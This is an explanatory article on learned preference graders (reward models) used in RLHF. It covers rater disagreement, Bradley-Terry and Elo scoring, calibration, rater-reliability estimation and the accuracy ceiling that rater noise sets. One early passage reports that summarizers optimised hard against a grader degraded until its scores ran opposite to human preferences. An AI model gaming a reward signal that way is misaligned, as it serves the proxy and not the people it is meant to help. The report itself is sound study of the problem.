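# How accurate a learned preference grader can be when its human raters disagree

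## Graders, raters and the three things accuracy can mean

A preference grader is a machine-learning model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. The outputs are usually texts from a language model, such as two summaries of the same article or two replies to the same question. Most of the technical literature calls the grader a reward model and calls the raters, who make the comparisons, labelers or annotators.

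Developers use graders to judge qualities that no formula captures, such as tone, helpfulness or the quality of a summary. They judge a grader largely by its accuracy, the share of pairs on which its choice matches some reference answer. Because raters contradict one another and themselves, no grader can match every human answer, and measured accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling depends first of all on whose answer counts as right.

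### How a grader is made

The method took its modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a model to predict which clip a person would pick. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text. For each Reddit post, they collected summaries from several sources and had hired raters choose the better summary in a pair. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

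The grader was built from a language model that could already summarize, with an added output layer that returns a single score for a post and its summary. Training adjusted the model so that the summary the rater preferred tended to score higher than the one the rater rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one summary to the other.

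A developer can use a finished grader to score several answers to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N sampling. The developer can also train another model using the grader's scores as rewards, so that the model shifts towards outputs that score well. The whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to training this model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages in building current language models. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers now also train models directly on the result of that check. RLHF mainly supplies style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, and these are also where raters have the most room to disagree.

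A grader stands in for the raters, but its scores can stop matching their preferences. As Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers harder against an early grader, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the grader's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Accuracy on a test set only partly protects against this. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for graders, describes a good accuracy score as necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF training.

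### Preference probability, margin and rater agreement

A pair's preference probability, p, is the chance that a rater drawn at random from some population prefers the first of two outputs for the same prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition and proposes graders that read both outputs at once and return p directly, without scoring each output separately. The value of p depends on both the pair and the population, so it may be quite different for doctors and patients comparing the same two pieces of medical advice. The definition leaves out ties, which many studies let raters declare but then exclude from the data.

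The margin, m = |2p − 1|, measures how far a pair is from an even split. It is 0 when p = 0.5 and 1 when all raters agree. Pairs with p = 0.75 and p = 0.25 both have a margin of 0.5, since they differ only in the direction of the preference.

Rater agreement, A, is the probability that two independently drawn raters give the same answer on a pair, averaged over all pairs. If a rater chooses the first output with probability p, two raters both choose it with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)². For p = 0.75, the sum is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, so two randomly chosen raters disagree more than a third of the time even when three-quarters of raters favour the same output. Expected agreement cannot fall below 50%, the level two raters would reach by choosing at random.

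A made-up test set of 100 pairs illustrates these quantities. In 40 of the pairs, p = 0.95, so raters nearly all agree. In another 40, p = 0.75. In the remaining 20, p = 0.5, so raters split evenly. This example is simpler than any real dataset, where p varies continuously from pair to pair and nobody knows it exactly.

### Three standards for one percentage

Suppose a developer reports that a grader is 75% accurate. This means the grader matched an answer key 75% of the time, and in practice that key takes one of three forms.

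The cheapest of the three measures is agreement with one rater's answer. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested graders this way on 16,038 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the replies of two anonymous models. It excluded ties and counted a grader as correct when it chose the same reply as the one user who had voted on that pair.

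Alternatively, several raters judge each pair and the majority decides the answer, which removes some of the noise. In the summarization study, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters agreed 77% of the time.

The third standard is the true quality of the outputs, whatever raters think of them. For some tasks a program can check this. Frick and colleagues took questions from mathematics, coding and other benchmarks, generated 32 responses to each, checked every response mechanically, and asked graders to choose between a correct one and an incorrect one. The best grader of 2024 in that test, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% over five benchmarks, scoring 79% on one set of mathematics problems and 59% on a set of hard science questions. For tasks that no program can check, such as writing a condolence letter, researchers rely on a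 judgement they trust more, often their own. This is a weaker standard than true quality. The summarization researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the subset they measured, and they cautioned against treating researchers' labels as a gold standard on tasks where people may reasonably differ.

A single pair with p = 0.75 shows how far the three kinds of accuracy can diverge for a grader that always picks the output most raters favour.

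| Answer key | How often the grader is right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 75% | Three raters in four choose that output |
| Majority of three raters | 84% | All three choose it (0.75³ = 0.42) or exactly two do (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42) |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | The grader picks the majority's favourite by construction |
| True quality | 100% or 0% | The favoured output either is the better one or is not |

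The grader makes the same choice in every row. "75% accurate", with no mention of which accuracy is meant, could therefore describe a grader that predicts its raters as well as possible or one that gets a quarter of checkable facts wrong.

The majority preference can depend on which group of raters is asked. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a real difference between the groups than it seems, because with only two raters in each, some reversals happen by chance. If crowd and experts had an identical p of 0.75, they would still oppose each other on 18% of the pairs where each group was unanimous (2 × 0.5625 × 0.0625, divided by 0.625²).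 Jha also compared three language models, prompted to act as judges, with both groups. All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unclear, but on this evidence, a judge's or grader's rate of agreement with humans would be different if its makers had hired different raters.

### Three reasons for contradictory answers

A p of 0.75 records that a quarter of the answers go the other way, and nothing about why.

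Raters sometimes slip. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the outputs are 102 and 112. A rater who can multiply might pick 112 one day, by reading too fast or clicking the wrong side, and 102 on another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters contradict themselves by giving the same people the same comparisons in two sessions. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when their first-session answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". The sample is small, so the overall rate has a standard error of about five points. Some of the reversals are surely not slips, since a person who barely prefers one reply can change sides without misreading anything. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions, in which case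 part of this variation is not random.

Other contradictions come from taste. For a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one output lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves it to personal preference in 53. A rater could prefer either without making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements it examined in MultiPref and 44% of those in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Errors in the outputs, which raters may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% of them. A disagreement could have more than one cause. The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not rater error. The percentages come from small hand-coded samples, and the coders agreed only moderately on the causes (a Cohen's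 kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the ordering is more reliable than the exact figures. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating inattention and unclear guidelines as sources of noise, and differing beliefs and experience as sources of signal that a dataset should keep.

A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. For example, raters might compare two answers to the question "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?" One output confidently gives ten cents, and the other gives five cents without showing any working. Five cents is correct, because a five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat make $1.10, but ten cents comes to mind first. If seven in ten raters choose it, p is 0.7 in favour of the wrong output. The textbook *Deep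 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar bias, in which a labeler rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The votes alone rarely show which of these is at work. Stiennon and colleagues print two summaries of a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. Seven raters split four to three between them. One summary covers her worries broadly but gets a detail wrong, and the other is accurate but misses the point of the post. The four may have cared more about coverage, or they may have overlooked the error. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a mouse-tracking interface to record how raters moved through the text. It treats differing opinions as difficult to separate from low confidence and careless work, and offers reading traces as one source of evidence.

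Asking the same people twice helps more. Two populations could both have p = 0.75 on some pair. In the first, everyone leans the same way but departs from that leaning at random a quarter of the time. In the second, three quarters of the people firmly prefer one output and the rest firmly prefer the other. When asked again, members of the first population repeat their own answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), the same rate at which two independent raters agree, while members of the second always repeat theirs. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), separates systematic from random variation on this basis, since only systematic variation has structure a model can learn. A grader given each rater's identity could predict the second population's answers perfectly, but would gain nothing on the first. Re-asking does not expose a shared bias, however, because raters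 who believe the ball costs ten cents will mostly still believe it next week. Finding that kind of error requires someone to work out the correct answer.

### Calibration

Most graders give a probability with each choice, which accuracy doesn't measure. A grader is calibrated if outcomes it gives a probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. A grader that is right on 75% of pairs and gives each of its choices a probability of 75% is perfectly calibrated. A second grader could make the same choices but give each one a probability of 99%. Its accuracy would still be 75%, but a developer who trusted its probabilities would expect one error per hundred pairs and get twenty-five.

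The Brier score does distinguish the two graders. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the choice was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The calibrated grader scores 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.19 and the overconfident one 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.99² = 0.245. A grader that flipped a coin and always reported 50% would score 0.25, barely worse than the overconfident one. It would also be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone isn't enough to judge a grader either.

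Real graders have tended to be overconfident on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a leading grader of 2024, on MultiPref. The grader gave its preferred output an average probability of 0.84 where raters agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most raters had called the pair a tie. An average slightly above 0.5 would be unremarkable on ties, because it always uses the probability of the preferred output, but 0.76 is much higher. A smaller grader that the researchers trained on majority labels, which don't record how close the vote was, averaged 0.66 on the ties, and a version trained on every individual answer averaged 0.58.

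Calibration, like accuracy, is always relative to a standard. A grader that gives the ten-cent answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated to the raters in that example, even though the answer is wrong.

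## How Bradley-Terry and Elo turn rater noise into scores

A grader has to produce scores, but raters only say which of two outputs they prefer. If raters never contradicted one another, their answers would rank the outputs but not show how far apart their scores should be. When raters disagree, the size of the majority indicates the distance. An output that nineteen raters in twenty prefer gets a bigger lead over its rival than one that three in four prefer, and the Bradley-Terry model specifies how much bigger.

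The model gives each output a score r and sets the preference probability for a pair at

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Solving for the gap gives r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. In the hundred-pair example, the gap is ln 19 = 2.94 for the pairs with p = 0.95, ln 3 = 1.10 for the pairs with p = 0.75, and 0 for the even pairs.

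*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry unknowingly repeated in 1952. The paper also collects more than a dozen ways of deriving the formula. The most useful derivation here starts from raters who make errors.

### Noisy impressions of quality

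Suppose each output has a true quality q. A rater perceives that quality plus a random error, and picks whichever output seems better. Louis Thurstone proposed this account of comparisons in 1927. The probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends on how the errors are distributed.

Bradley-Terry follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Say output 1 strikes the rater as having quality x. Output 2 seems worse with probability exp(−exp(q₂ − x)). Output 1 gives the impression x with density exp(q₁ − x) · exp(−exp(q₁ − x)). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible x gives

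p = ∫ exp(q₁ − x) · exp(−(exp(q₁) + exp(q₂)) · exp(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = exp(−x) gives the integral of exp(q₁) · exp(−(exp(q₁) + exp(q₂)) · t) over t from zero to infinity, which equals exp(q₁) / (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with qualities in place of scores. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution.

Thurstone assumed normal errors. If each error has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, and p is the normal cumulative probability of (q₁ − q₂) / (σ√2). Hamilton and colleagues take from work of the 1960s one argument for choosing between normal and Gumbel errors, based on how a rater forms an impression. The errors are normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and often Gumbel if it is the strongest of them.

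In practice, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model usually fit data about equally well. Their predictions differ mainly on pairs of very unequal quality. If a quality gap produces a 75% preference under both models, a gap three times as large produces 96.4% under Bradley-Terry and 97.8% under Thurstone's model. Raters should therefore prefer the worse item about 3.6% of the time if Bradley-Terry is right and 2.2% if Thurstone's model is. Detecting that difference takes many ratings of very unequal pairs.

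*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula by assuming that every rater is perfectly consistent but has personal leanings, and that the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. A fitted score gap therefore can't show whether raters were careless or had different tastes.

### From answers to a training loss

If the answers are independent, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its individual answers. This product is the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the scores that make it as large as possible. Developers get the same result by minimizing its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For one comparison, in which the chosen output scores r_c and the rejected one r_r, the loss is

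−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_c − r_r)))) = ln(1 + exp(r_r − r_c)).

Lambert notes that both forms appear in the literature on graders. With a score gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 if the rater prefers the higher-scoring output and 1.39 if the rater prefers the other.

During training, each rating changes the gap between two responses' scores. If the model gives the higher-scored response a probability P of being preferred, a rating for that response widens the gap in proportion to 1 − P, and a rating against it narrows the gap in proportion to P. When three-quarters of raters prefer that response, these changes balance at 0.75 × (1 − P) = 0.25 × P, so P = 0.75. With enough ratings, the model would therefore reach the true preference probability.

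The logarithm is essential to this. Lambert warns that maximizing the average probability of the answers is a different objective from maximizing their average log-probability. For the same pair, the average probability would be 0.75P + 0.25(1 − P), or 0.25 + 0.5P, which rises until P reaches 1. A grader trained that way would set P to 1 even though a quarter of raters disagree.

Even with the right loss, a pair on which all raters agree has no best finite score gap, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores across a whole set of outputs: however the set is split into two groups, some output in each group must have beaten one in the other at least once, so the comparisons must include some upsets.

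Grader training rarely comes near this condition. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical training set for a grader, each output appears in only one comparison, so N outputs give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each output would take at least on the order of N log N. The grader instead computes scores from features of the text, which lets it use thousands of similar pairs to make a prediction about one pair. If 400 pairs look alike to the grader and raters chose the more detailed output in 300 of them, it can learn a preference of about 75% for detail even if no pair appears twice. However, it can recover p for a pair only to the extent that its features identify the right neighbours.

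The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. If raters compare only outputs for the same prompt, their answers don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A reply that scores 3 on a request for a poem isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a tax question.

### Why careless raters make outputs look alike

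If the errors have scale b instead of 1, the same derivation gives p as the logistic function of (q₁ − q₂) / b. The comparisons determine only this ratio, not q₁ − q₂ and b separately. Sun and colleagues observe that the scale can be absorbed into the scores.

Suppose two pools of raters judge the same pair of outputs, whose quality gap is 2. The careful pool, with b = 1, prefers the better output 88% of the time, while the careless pool, with b = 2, prefers it 73% of the time. The careful pool would also prefer it 73% of the time if the gap were 1, so a grader trained on the careless pool learns gaps half as large as one trained on the careful pool.

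With enough data, this doesn't change which output the grader prefers, because halving every gap preserves the order, but it does affect anything that depends on the size of a score. If a developer uses scores as rewards and switches to a cheaper pool of raters, the rewards may shrink even though the outputs are no closer in quality. The smaller gaps would still be calibrated to the new pool.

### The Elo update

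Elo ratings apply the Bradley-Terry model one comparison at a time. The physicist Arpad Elo devised them for chess, and the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted them in 1970. They later became a common way to rank language models by public vote, with each model treated as a player and the rater's choice as the result of a game.

Before a comparison, the system computes an expected score for player 1 from the current ratings,

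E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)),

and afterwards it adds K × (S − E) to player 1's rating, where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Player 2 loses the same number of points. The constant K sets how much one result counts. With K = 32, a model rated 200 points above its opponent gains 7.7 points by winning and drops 24.3 by losing, because a loss is the more surprising result.

Elo's expected score is the Bradley-Terry probability, with ratings measured in points instead of log-odds. Elo uses a base of 10 and a divisor of 400, so one unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10 ≈ 173.7 points.

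| Elo gap | Log-odds | Odds | Preference for the higher-rated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A preference probability of 0.75 corresponds to 191 points and one of 0.95 to 511.

After each answer, the update moves the scores a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss on that answer. A win raises a score in proportion to 1 − E, and a loss lowers it in proportion to E. Adjusting parameters this way, one example at a time, is called stochastic gradient descent, and graders learn by a version of it too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) recovers Elo's original updates by setting the step size to 16 or 32. Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that the update matches gradient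 descent exactly only for the logistic curve. Elo's own version used Thurstone's normal curve, so it only approximates gradient descent on the likelihood.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested Bradley-Terry on eight datasets and found it false on all of them. They explain why Elo can still predict well by treating it as gradient descent. Over a long enough run, the average loss of this kind of gradient descent is guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed set of scores chosen in hindsight, whatever process produced the results.

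### Ratings that never settle

Because the step size stays fixed, each new result moves the rating, even after a million comparisons. The long-run size of these fluctuations is easiest to calculate for a model that only faces opponents with fixed ratings.

Suppose the model wins with probability p. At its correct rating, a win adds K(1 − p) points and a loss takes away Kp. These average to zero but have a variance of K²p(1 − p), so each comparison adds that much random movement. If the rating drifts D points too high, the expected score becomes too high by about p(1 − p)D / 173.7, and the next result pulls the rating back by K times that amount on average. The variance V stops growing when the pull removes as much as the results add:

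K²p(1 − p) = 2 × K × p(1 − p) × V / 173.7.

The p(1 − p) cancels, so V = 86.9K regardless of the opponents' strength, ignoring a small correction that matters only for large K. The long-run standard deviation is √V, which is 53 points at K = 32 and 19 points at K = 4.

When all the ratings move at once, the formula still holds approximately. Szczecinski quotes it for players who all meet one another and checks it on 30 simulated players. With K = 60, the formula gives a standard deviation of 72 points, and the simulation gave 76. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove more generally that ratings converge to a stable distribution around the true strengths rather than to the strengths themselves. For small K, the average error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K. They also note that the centre of the distribution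 typically differs slightly from the true strengths.

The gap between two models' ratings has twice the variance of a single rating, so its standard deviation is √(173.7K), or 75 points at K = 32. Szczecinski suggests treating a lead smaller than this as inconclusive. FIDE uses K = 10 for chess players who have ever reached 2400, according to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), which lowers the threshold to 42 points. Szczecinski found fewer than 20 points between neighbours in the top twenty of March 2026, so even those leads are inconclusive by this standard.

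A smaller K makes a rating fluctuate less but also makes it slower to approach its correct value. Against opponents of equal strength, a starting error shrinks to about a third after 695/K comparisons, which is 22 comparisons at K = 32 and 174 at K = 4. FIDE gives new players K = 40 so that their ratings adjust faster.

Random fluctuation in the ratings also makes Elo's predictions overconfident. The highest-rated players tend to be both strong and lucky, so their leads exaggerate their advantage. In Szczecinski's simulation with K = 60, dividing every rating gap by 1.45 gave the best predictions. A 200-point lead then meant a win rate of about 69%, compared with 76% under the standard formula.

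### Fitting all the comparisons at once

A chess player's skill changes over time, so it makes sense to give old games less weight. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so its early comparisons are as informative as its latest ones. A batch fit, which maximizes the Bradley-Terry likelihood over the whole dataset, weights them all equally.

A rating's precision depends on how much information each comparison gives about the rating gap. With the gap measured in log-odds, this is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. Against an equal opponent of known rating, 1,000 comparisons give 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 units of information, so the standard error is 1/√250 = 0.063 in log-odds, or 11 Elo points. It would be 19 points if the opponent were 400 points weaker, because most of the results would be predictable.

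The error in a batch Bradley-Terry fit keeps falling as comparisons accumulate, while the random fluctuation in an Elo rating eventually stops shrinking. Setting the two formulas equal shows that an Elo rating with K = 32 never becomes more precise than a batch fit to 43 comparisons between equally strong items. With K = 4, the limit is 347 comparisons.

Another disadvantage of Elo for fixed models is that shuffling the same votes changes the ratings. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual remedy of shuffling the votes many times and averaging the results. They compared this method, using 1,000 shuffles, with a batch fit on votes from Chatbot Arena. Predictions were almost equally good, with a mean squared error of 0.1238 for averaged Elo and 0.1234 for the batch fit, but the rankings differed for a few closely matched models. Elo placed Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, apparently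 because Koala had many wins over weak opponents. The batch fit reversed their order. The case for the batch fit is therefore stronger when ranking fixed models, though the gain in predictive accuracy is negligible.

### What random slips do to the gaps

Bradley-Terry treats errors as misperceptions, which become rare when the quality gap is large. Slips can happen on any pair, however obvious the answer.

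If a fraction ε of answers are flipped, a true preference probability p appears as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 10%, the apparent probability cannot exceed 90%, so the apparent score gap cannot exceed ln 9 = 2.20 on the Bradley-Terry scale, or 382 Elo points. The table shows what happens below that limit.

| True gap in log-odds | True preference | Preference with 10% of answers flipped | Apparent gap |
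|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |

A careless pool with larger misperceptions would shrink every gap by the same factor, but slips shrink large gaps much more than small ones. This breaks the Bradley-Terry rule that log-odds gaps add up. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 4. With slips, those two gaps appear as 1.42 each, for a total of 2.83 before rounding, while the direct comparison of A and C gives 2.05. No set of three scores can match all of these figures, even though every rater in this example perceives quality as the model assumes.

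Bradley-Terry scores can't fit all three pairs exactly. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores differ by 1.21 between neighbours and by 2.43 between A and C. The model then predicts that raters prefer A to B 77% of the time, when the data show 80%, and A to C 92% of the time, when the data show 89%. It underestimates the preference in the close pairs and overestimates it between A and C, and more data wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

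A slip rate of 10% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 73.9% of "much better" answers stayed the same between sessions. If slips in either session caused all the reversals, the slip rate would be about 15%, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The rate would be lower if some reversals were changes of mind.

Mixing careful and careless raters also makes gaps fall short of their sum, though the effect is weaker, so a shortfall doesn't prove that raters slipped. If half the pool has b = 1 and half has b = 2, true gaps of 2 and 4 appear as 1.42 and 2.61, and 2.61 is less than twice 1.42. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at individual raters.

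### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Several methods estimate the reliability of raters together with the quality of what they judge. The oldest in common use, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes each item has a correct category that nobody observes. It gives each rater a table of error rates, with one rate for each combination of correct and reported category. The method repeatedly estimates the correct categories, giving more weight to reliable raters, and then re-estimates the error rates by comparing each rater's reports with those estimates.

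Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, combines this idea with Bradley-Terry, in effect giving each rater their own slip rate. If rater k reports the intended answer with probability η, the model's probability that k prefers output 1 is ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), where p comes from the score gap as before. A rater with η near 1 is reliable, one with η = 0.5 is choosing at random, and one with η near 0 has probably misread the instructions and is picking the worse output.

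Liu and colleagues adjust the other kind of error with am-ELO, which multiplies the score gap by a reliability for each rater before applying the logistic function. A small positive reliability acts like a large error scale b, and a negative one marks a rater who tends to contradict the overall ranking. The fit can't determine unique scores and reliabilities, because doubling all the scores and halving all the reliabilities gives the same probabilities. Reversing the sign of both also leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns the ranking upside down. Liu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reliabilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most raters answer in good faith. Without this requirement, five runs from different starting points produced rankings in opposite directions.

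All such methods need raters who judge some of the same pairs. In a simple example, every pair has a correct answer and raters A, B and C make mistakes independently. A and B agree on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with C on 66%. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.64 for A and B, and 0.32 for each of them with C. If a rater's skill is defined as twice their accuracy minus 1, each of these figures is the product of two raters' skills. A's skill squared is therefore 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 70% for C. With only A and B, the 82% agreement could also come from one perfect rater and one who is right 82% of the time.

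If votes on identical pairs are the only evidence, each pair therefore needs at least three ratings. Crowd-BT and am-ELO can work with fewer ratings per pair, because a rater who compares X with Y can be checked against others who compared X with Z and Z with Y. This helps when the same few dozen models are compared repeatedly, but not when every output in a training set appears once, with one label, unless the grader links the comparisons by recognizing similar outputs.

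Each rater also has to give enough answers for their slip rate to be estimated. Even with a known answer key, 50 answers from someone who slips 10% of the time estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish the rater from one who slips 30% of the time, but hardly from one who slips 15% of the time. Liu and colleagues started with data from 33,000 conversations and about 13,000 IP addresses. They dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left 42 raters and 4,321 votes.

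Among those 42, modelling reliability lowered the mean squared error of predictions from 0.1234 to 0.1208, a gain smaller than the reported spread of either figure. The method was better at identifying raters whose votes the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for instance by flipping them. It scored about 90% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Real raters are seldom that unreliable, so reliability estimates look more useful for removing the worst raters than for adjusting how much weight everyone else gets.

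These methods also measure a rater's reliability by agreement with other raters, which can differ from accuracy. On a dataset full of questions like the bat-and-ball one, any of them would rate the careful minority as unreliable and give their votes less weight.

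## The accuracy ceiling that rater noise sets

A grader that predicted p exactly for every pair in a test would still get some answers wrong, because the test scores it against one rater's choice, and p determines only how likely each choice is.

If 75% of raters prefer the first output in a pair (p = 0.75), a grader matches a randomly drawn rater 75% of the time by picking the first output and 25% of the time by picking the second. Choosing between them at random doesn't help. A grader that imitated the raters by picking the first output 75% of the time would match 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. The best policy is to always pick the output that most raters prefer, which matches a randomly drawn rater with probability max(p, 1 − p).

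The larger of p and 1 − p equals (1 + m)/2, where m is the margin. Writing E for the average over the pairs in the test, the single-label ceiling is therefore

C = E[max(p, 1 − p)] = (1 + E[m]) / 2.

In the hundred-pair example, the best grader matches, on average, 38 of the 40 pairs with p = 0.95, 30 of the 40 with p = 0.75 and 10 of the 20 evenly split pairs, so C = 78%. Calculating C from the margins gives the same result. The margins are 0.9, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.56 over the hundred pairs, and (1 + 0.56)/2 = 0.78.

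Statisticians call the remaining 22% the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, point out that it can be computed from the probabilities alone, without training a model or seeing the items. A larger grader or a better training method can bring accuracy closer to C but doesn't change C itself.

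A grader that scores 70% on the hundred pairs gets 30 wrong, and on average 22 of those errors are unavoidable. The best possible grader would score only 8 points higher. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) similarly divides the errors on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and estimates that at least a third of the error is irreducible.

Under Bradley-Terry, the best grader picks the higher-scoring output, so the ceiling is the average logistic function of the absolute score gap:

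C = E[1 / (1 + exp(−|r₁ − r₂|))].

The gaps of 2.94, 1.10 and 0 reproduce the example's 95%, 75% and 50%. If raters became twice as noisy, every gap would halve and the ceiling C would fall to 67.9%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), one of the limits on how much a developer can gain by optimizing against a grader also depends on rater noise relative to the spread of the true rewards.

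### Rater agreement is a floor under the ceiling

Studies usually report how often raters agree with one another, but that figure isn't necessarily the ceiling on a grader's accuracy. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. For pairwise choices, the exact relationship between agreement and the ceiling is easy to calculate.

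Two independent raters agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². Replacing p with (1 + m)/2 and 1 − p with (1 − m)/2 turns this into (1 + m²)/2, so

A = (1 + E[m²]) / 2.

The formula for A differs from the formula for C only in that m is squared. Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so A is never larger than C. In the hundred-pair example, the squared margins are 0.81, 0.25 and 0, and their average over the hundred pairs is 0.424. Raters therefore agree 71.2% of the time, 6.8 points below the ceiling of 78%.

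Agreement also limits how high the ceiling can be. The variance of m, E[m²] − E[m]², can't be negative, so E[m] is at most the square root of E[m²], which is √(2A − 1). Together, the two inequalities give

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

In the example, the upper limit is (1 + √0.424)/2 = 82.6%, so we can tell from the agreement rate alone that the ceiling is between 71.2% and 82.6%.

| Rater agreement (A) | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
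|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 73% | 73% | 83.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

The ceiling equals agreement only if every margin m is 0 or 1, so that m² = m on every pair. With A = 73%, raters would have to be unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. The best grader would match raters' choices on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones, or 73% in total.

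The ceiling is highest when the margin is the same on every pair. With A = 73%, about 84% of raters would then prefer the favoured output each time. The margin is the same if every pair has an obvious answer and raters slip at random at a constant rate. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this case as an example, with two classes that never overlap and a fixed proportion of the labels flipped.

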